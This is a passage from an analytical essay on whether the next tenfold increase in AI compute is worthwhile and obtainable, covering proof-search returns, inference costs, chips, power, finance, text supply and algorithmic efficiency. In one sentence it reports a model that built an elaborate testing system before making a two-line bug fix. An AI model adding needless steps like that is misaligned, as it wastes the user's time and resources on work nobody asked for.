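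For 56 of the remaining conjectures, 172 completed attempts produced no solution. By the coverage formula, this is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1.7% per attempt. Thirty attempts at each conjecture would solve about a quarter of them if the true rate were 1% on every one, and none if it were zero. Two to five attempts per conjecture cannot distinguish between these cases, so the experiment does not show how much the next tenfold increase would help.

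Some of the remaining conjectures were solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by the end of October. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Without figures for the compute used in both the successful and failed attempts, those proofs provide little evidence about the return to compute.

Knowing which problems are worth attempting also helps. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in August, users got two older models to solve one of them in an ordinary chat, according to a comment quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Anyone who starts with a problem that a model has already solved avoids all the failed attempts at other problems.

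The $300 also had to pay for both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. The proof of an earlier Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. GPT-6 Astra may have found arguments that it could not write out in full within the budget. If so, ten times the budget could produce more verified proofs even if the model had no better ideas.

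### Whether inference costs last

Ord worries about progress that depends on longer reasoning, because developers pay for inference with every answer. He also suggests that the cost of running AI agents may be rising faster than the length of the tasks they can do, though he admits in the discussion thread that his data gave only weak evidence of this.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of any particular ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the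 faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Someone who always wants the best available model may therefore never see a lower bill, even as older abilities get cheaper. If the hardest tasks take ten times more inference compute each year and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10, the change in the cost of attempting them ranges between staying level and doubling.

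Epoch AI is cautious about how far the trend can go. Developers often cut costs by training a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to serve as capable general agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that a shortage of chips could push prices up too, particularly for the long inputs that agents use.

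A model can cost more to run because it is taking on larger tasks, without becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A contractor who spends a month on a house costs more than one who spends a day on a fence, but is not less productive. Cost becomes a barrier when a model costs more than a person who could do the same work.

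The dispute also affects whether more RL is worth its cost. Ord estimates that ten times more RL compute gives only the same improvement as about 3.2 times more inference compute. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on RL. A tenfold increase has a one-time cost of another $900 million. Making every answer 3.2 times as expensive adds $2.20 for each dollar the developer would otherwise have spent on inference. At Ord's rate, RL is therefore cheaper if that inference spending would have exceeded about $410 million over the model's lifetime. For a popular model, RL can be the better purchase even if the same proportional increase in inference compute would improve answers much more. For a proof that has to be found only once, a longer search makes more sense.

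## Whether the next tenfold increase can be obtained

A developer can get the returns described so far only if it can obtain the compute. A larger training run requires enough chips, electricity, text and money, and the developer often has to wait while other companies build the data centres.

### How long a tenfold increase takes

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to grow tenfold. When g is 5, that is 1/0.699 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. When g is 2, it is 1/0.301 = 3.3 years.

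Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The 90% range is 4 to 6, at which a tenfold increase takes 15 to 20 months.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of the AI chip clusters that developers use for training. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan about $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Epoch AI tracks the largest single data centre using satellite images, permits and company statements.

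| What grows | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 17 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 1.9 years |
| Performance of leading clusters | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Power needs of leading clusters | 2.0 times | 3.3 years |
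| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 1.9 times | 3.6 years |
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 rate | 1.77 times | 4.0 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |

Spending grows more slowly than cluster performance because a dollar buys more computing performance each year. Power use also grows more slowly because newer chips use less energy per operation. Training compute has grown faster than cluster performance, partly because developers have also trained each model for longer.

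### Why training compute cannot keep its lead

Pilz and colleagues report that the leading company-owned clusters became 3.0 times faster each year, measured in whichever number format ran fastest, while the largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, in line with an earlier estimate.

Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. A 100-day run would grow to a year in just under four years, and Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to go beyond a year because they will want to start again with better methods. If run length stopped growing and clusters kept improving at 3.0 times a year, training compute would grow at 3.0 times a year too, and a tenfold increase would take 2.1 years instead of 1.6.

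Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. In principle, a company could therefore get a tenfold increase by devoting a whole cluster to one run. It would have to give up the experiments and other work it uses the cluster for, and it could get this increase only once.

Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation worldwide.

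Suppose their joint share of the world's compute starts at 20%, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year and reaches about 80% in five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, their share reaches about 80% in three years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

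*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require companies to more than double their capital spending every year, even with better chips. If chips improve at the dashboard's rate of 1.49 times a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

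Compute would still grow after a slowdown. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, improvements in chips alone would let that money buy ten times as much performance after 5.8 years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. A tenfold increase would then take between 4.3 and 5.7 years instead of 17 months.

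### Chips

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock of computing power had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

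Memory is a large part of the problem. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its processor. In 2024, Epoch AI named this memory and advanced packaging, which joins it to the processor, as the main limits on chip production. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory's share of component costs for AI chips at 63%, up from 52% in early 2024.

Some suppliers can expand quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and most of the world's AI compute comes from Nvidia.

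Training also competes with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough estimate from May that global capacity to generate tokens was growing 3 to 4 times a year and demand about 10 times. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. In November, *AI scaling* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Serving customers more efficiently could free some chips for training, unless rising demand uses up the added capacity.

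### Electricity

The leading cluster in early 2019 needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025, the leading cluster was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 US households use. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and hardware, and expect power to be the main constraint.

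Since that study, the power capacity of the largest sites has grown at least as fast as the study found. Epoch AI's dashboard puts the largest AI data centres of November 2026 at nearly one gigawatt, roughly three times Colossus's 300 megawatts 20 months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.8 years.

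The record for computing capacity has risen faster. Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. Colossus had about 100,000 in September 2024, and its successor, Colossus 2, had an estimated 1.5 million in November 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest planned site in its data, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2. If the record grew from Hyperion's size at the trend rate of 3.3 times a year, it would reach 15 million, ten times the capacity of Colossus 2, in early 2029. The trend is based on only ten past records, several set by the same sites, and adding plausible errors to the data gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

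In the spring of 2026, the largest AI data center was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. A site with ten times the computing capacity would need roughly 11 gigawatts and $350 billion if it used the same chips. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, waiting two years would reduce the power needed to about 6 gigawatts. If all the costs fell as fast as the price of chip performance over those two years, the site would cost about $160 billion. That is probably too low, because buildings and power equipment have not been getting cheaper that quickly.

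The cost is about a fifth of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026, but supplying 6 gigawatts to one site would be hard. Before AI, the largest industrial power users, such as aluminium smelters, used around one gigawatt. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that one-gigawatt sites existed but that finding a five-gigawatt site would be difficult. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build.

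A developer can avoid some of this by training one model across several campuses, each with its own grid connection. Epoch AI says this is uncommon, but that developers have shown it can work on a smaller scale. It also estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the equipment to power a run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, and that companies could add gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. An electricity shortage is therefore more likely to delay the next tenfold increase than to prevent it.

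### Money

Large cloud companies paid for most of the build-out from their own profits, but their spending is growing faster than their operating cash flow. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grows about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grows 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment publication, estimates that this would happen a quarter earlier. One year after that point, spending would be 1.7/1.23 = 1.38 times operating cash flow, and after two years it would be 1.9 times.

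Amazon's cash from operations rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

The companies can borrow or sell shares, and most have large reserves. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion from investors, and Amazon sold bonds. Analysts' forecasts for capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so the narrowing cash margin had not yet held the companies back. Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. But each further year at these rates makes the build-out more dependent on outside investors and lenders, who can change their minds before a data centre is finished.

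### Text

With ten times the compute, compute-optimal training needs a model about 3.2 times as large and about 3.2 times as much text, if both grow equally. Chinchilla's published constants give 3.5 times as much text, and the corrected constants give 3.1 times as much.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted for low-quality text and for the benefit of training on good text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, they expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

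At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest on public record, needs 41 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute raises that to 129 trillion, and a hundred times to 408 trillion. The central estimate is therefore enough for one tenfold increase but not two, and the low end falls slightly short of one. These figures assume that the whole run is pre-training on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and scores instead of more web pages, but its returns follow different curves.

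Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what happens when a developer uses the same text repeatedly. In about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens, they found almost no loss from using the text four times instead of finding new text. They then fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))),

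where U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Three repetitions make a text worth 3.7 times its length, compared with 4 times for new text. Even endless repetition makes it worth only 16.4 times its length.

By this formula, a developer who had used every text once could get the 3.2-fold increase in text needed for ten times the compute by making 3.3 passes through the same text. A hundredfold increase in compute would need ten times the text, or 14.5 passes, and no number of passes would be enough for a thousandfold increase. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues also found diminishing returns from making a model too large for its supply of distinct text. The 300 trillion tokens already include the benefit of repetition, so a developer cannot count it twice.

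Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied how to train models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, using only 200 million tokens. Adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made the model memorise it. They prevented this by making weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several separate models and averaged their predictions. They projected that, with unlimited compute, these changes together would match the standard method with 5.2 times less text. Training a single smaller model to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

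A saving of that size on large models would more than cover the extra text for a tenfold increase. But Kim and colleagues relied on extrapolation to claim that the saving lasts, and 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much text as they used. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found another way to use more compute in place of more text. They trained diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, so each pass over a text gives them different words to predict. These models kept improving on repeated text long after ordinary models had stopped, though they needed more compute.

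### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast so far

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade. The table compares these ranges with Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025 that was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column gives the number of tenfold increases from Grok 4 to each limit.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Tenfold increases beyond Grok 4 |
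|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3.8 to 5.3 |

The last constraint exists because training adjusts a model one batch of text at a time. Adding chips lets a developer process larger batches, but past a certain size, larger batches help less, and the model still needs many adjustments in sequence. Each adjustment takes longer in a larger model, so the length of the training run eventually limits how much compute it can use.

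Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which they have been. Epoch expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the New Carlisle campus passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. It also expected one developer to be able to use about 100 million H100-equivalents for training. Companies had bought only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, but if that total grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029.

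There is much less evidence about the training runs themselves. Grok 4 used about 25 times GPT-4's compute and came out 28 months later, which is almost exactly the fourfold yearly growth that the forecast assumed. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, but Epoch has little data on closed models from after early 2025, so someone may have trained a larger one without disclosing its compute. If compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would arrive in late 2029. It would arrive at the end of 2030 with threefold yearly growth, and in early 2032 with 2.5-fold growth.

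The hardware for ten times Grok 4's compute seems to exist already. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than 16-bit numbers but are less precise. If Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their peak, as Pilz and colleagues assume, they would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 49 days. With 16-bit numbers, it would take about twice as long. This assumes that xAI could use the whole site as one cluster and would stop using it for anything else. It also assumes that Grok 4 is the right starting point. If a developer has secretly trained a model with five times Grok 4's compute, the new run would use only twice as much compute as that model.

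Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, again found that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Whether it is worth the price

A tenfold increase in compute gets cheaper over time because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, so it grows about sixfold over the 17 months in which training compute grows tenfold.

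Even so, the benefit has to grow enough to justify the cost. An undated report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs a model wrote correctly from about 65% to 75%. It projected 80% for a billion-dollar model and 90% for a trillion-dollar model. Each extra percentage point costs $9 million in the step to $100 million and $180 million in the step to $1 billion. Record scores had already passed 90% when the report came out, because people had found better ways to use existing models. The report also described early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but Epoch AI's later figures do not support this.

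Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, thinks language models may become good enough for most purposes while further scaling remains possible but too expensive. He compares them to passenger aircraft. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, planes had been getting faster for decades, and the company's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and noise. Raffel also cites a programmer who asked a leading model to fix a small display bug. The model built an elaborate testing system before changing two lines of code, and Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better.

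Raffel somewhat overstates how fast costs grow. He applies Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth to cost, but the dashboard gives that rate for compute. After five years, costs would be about 3,100 times higher at his rate and 525 times higher at Epoch AI's rate for cost, which is 3.5 times a year. His argument still holds, because costs growing at the lower rate would also soon become unaffordable.

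The comparison with faster planes fits simple requests such as recipes, which don't need a model ten times larger, just as few passengers need to cross the Atlantic in three hours. It fits long programming tasks less well, because a weaker model may never finish them, whereas a slower plane still arrives. Epoch AI attributes much of the growth in demand in 2026 to coding and agents, where customers seem willing to pay for more capable models.

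Revenue growth is the best evidence against Raffel so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue has therefore grown almost as fast as the cost of training, and Anthropic's has grown faster.

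We cannot yet tell from revenue whether scaling pays for itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its revenue run rate in August. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Revenue also grows because of better methods, new products and more customers. To measure what scale adds, we would have to compare sales of the largest model with sales of one trained on a tenth of the compute, and no developer has published such a comparison.

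Raffel cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. If those costs rose sixfold with the next tenfold increase in compute, they would reach $60 billion. The larger models would then have to earn at least $50 billion more than the smaller ones over their lifetime, before counting the cost of running them. This is possible if revenue keeps tripling every year, since OpenAI's annualized revenue would pass $120 billion in August 2027. If costs rose sixfold again, the following tenfold increase would cost another $300 billion.

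## Better algorithms and data as substitutes for compute

A developer who can't get ten times more compute may reach the same performance with better algorithms or data. A new architecture, a better way of adjusting parameters or cleaner text can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express these savings as an equivalent increase in compute, so they can compare a better method with a larger computer.

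### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Researchers usually measure an improvement in algorithms or data by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old training recipe needs to reach a given loss or score divided by the compute the new one needs to reach it. If the old recipe needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who uses 10²⁰ FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

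If the gain g is the same at every scale, the power law for reducible loss becomes

R = a × (gC)^(−α) = (a × g^(−α)) × C^(−α).

The constant falls and the exponent stays the same. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, a threefold gain in efficiency lowers the constant by 16%.

The measured gain from a better algorithm often depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The gain would have looked smaller with an easier target, because the old method would have needed only a little more compute than the new one. If the target had been much harder, the old method might never have reached it, and the gain would have looked enormous.

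### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 results that language models had achieved on two standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They started from Chinchilla's formula and let the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow with the year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)),

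where Y₀ is a reference year and g and h are the growth rates due to better methods. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, they found that growth in physical compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

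*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures for the rate of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that it was about 4x a year, and a study of falling prices by Gundlach and colleagues implied about 3x.

Studies of more recent models give higher rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a December 2025 estimate of 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI looked at how quickly the smallest training run that reached a given benchmark score shrank between 2023 and 2025.

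| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with existing models | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with existing models | 57 times | 7 months |

These studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and other later training. MIRI's rate applies to matching existing performance, which is easier than exceeding it. A developer who is catching up can use an existing model to write training data or can train a small model to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example of imitation, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.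 Because these methods need a model that already performs well, the developer of the best model can't use them to replace a tenfold increase in compute.

The faster estimates also rest on very few models. Within MIRI's data, the yearly gain ranged from 2 times at one benchmark score to about 30,000 times at another, where the trend line was fitted to six models released over seven months. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

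A critic commenting on the forum version of MIRI's post argued that the high figures came from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted this result. Two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have been trained on more material resembling the benchmarks, and reasoning models move part of the compute from training to inference.

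Ho and colleagues' method has a different problem, which is that they assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill calculated that dropping this assumption could change the result by almost an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the gain in compute efficiency across all stages of training at about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Better methods would take 40 months to replace a tenfold increase in compute at the low end of that range, and 7 months at the high end.

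### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to identify the inventions that saved the compute, which a yearly rate does not show. They wanted to explain the gain from 2012 to 2023, which they estimated at 22,000 times based on Ho and colleagues' results.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a model with an older version to see how much the newer part helps. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a better normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule reduced it by less than 5%.

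Multiplying these separate gains overstated their combined effect. The individual gains from four modern parts multiplied to 3.55, but replacing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33. (Comparing individual runs instead of fitted curves gave 2.7.) For all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Removing one part from a modern model may do extra damage because the other parts were designed to work with it.

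To see whether the gains changed with scale, the team then trained LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers at many sizes. For each type, they subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

| Recipe | Scaling exponent | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% | 31,000 times |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 19% | 2,400 times |
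| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |

All three exponents are below Chinchilla's 0.154, but the text and tokens were different, so only the comparison within the table is informative.

These results directly test Ord's claim that better methods change the constant but not the exponent. His claim is nearly right for the years after the Transformer arrived. Together, all the changes between the early and modern Transformer raised the exponent by only 0.004, and switching optimisers made little difference. But moving from the LSTM to the Transformer raised the exponent by about a third or more.

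The gain from such a change grows with compute. For an LSTM to match a modern Transformer's loss, its compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. If the Transformer's compute grows by a factor of 10, the LSTM's must grow by a factor of 24, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

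Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text also becomes more valuable with scale, because the division under Kaplan's rule moves further from the best one. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's division, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla's division and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of that comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

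The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. Narrowing or widening the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% lowers the total to 485 or raises it to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent.

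If they are broadly right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. With no change in training method, a series of ever larger Transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against another Transformer. A forecast that assumes compute stops growing while algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its old rate would then be too optimistic. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but points out that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

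### How much comes from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of data from that of other improvements. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and the latest from a much larger web collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

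Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would not have been a fair measure, because each data collection teaches a model to predict a different kind of text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

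Multiplying the two factors gives a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' rate, but Patel and Han compared only small Transformers, so their estimate leaves out the switch from LSTMs and any gains that appear only in large models. The modest gain they found from model recipes is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a fifty-millionth of the compute of Grok 4. Experiments of that size can measure how much compute a method saves in a small model and whether two methods work well together. They can also reveal a difference in scaling exponents if they cover a wide enough range. They can't establish the saving in a frontier model, which may be larger or smaller. A small test would have badly underestimated the saving from the Transformer, and it may overestimate the saving from careful filtering.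 Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, but a large model can learn from messier material, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the large model has to train on it many times.

Patel and Han also warn that efficiency is a poor measure of what architecture research has achieved. Much of that research kept very large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. An architectural change might save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be necessary to use ten times more compute. They also did not test how far machine-written text can extend the supply of training data, which matters if further filtering of the same web pages yields less each time.

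### Small new models and large old ones

Sara Hooker, a former Google and Cohere researcher who now runs Adaption Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also found this trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

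Her examples show that parameter counts are a bad guide to performance, but they make the saving in compute look larger than it was. Llama 3 8B has about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual estimate, it used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, which is still a large saving for a model released seven months later.

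The comparison also changes the methods and the scale at the same time. It shows that better methods can outweigh a fivefold disadvantage in compute, but it doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping. Testing whether compute still helps would require holding the methods fixed. Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on about the same amount of text, and the larger one does better on standard tests. In Marin's Delphi family, which also kept one recipe, the largest model solved far more grade-school mathematics problems than the small ones. If some methods save more compute at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a developer with new methods has even more reason to use them in a large run.

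Hooker's position is partly about how developers will choose to spend their money. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), she said that making models bigger "is done" and that Transformers no longer gain from it. But when asked about Amodei's view that pre-training still yields gains, she replied that even if there are some, nobody will make a model four times larger in the next year. She considers reinforcement learning and inference compute better value. A company could agree with her about what to spend on next and still expect gains from larger models.

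Her examples more strongly support a narrower point about regulation, which she already raised in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A rule that covers only models above a fixed amount of training compute will miss increasingly capable models as methods improve.

### Whether a lead in compute lasts

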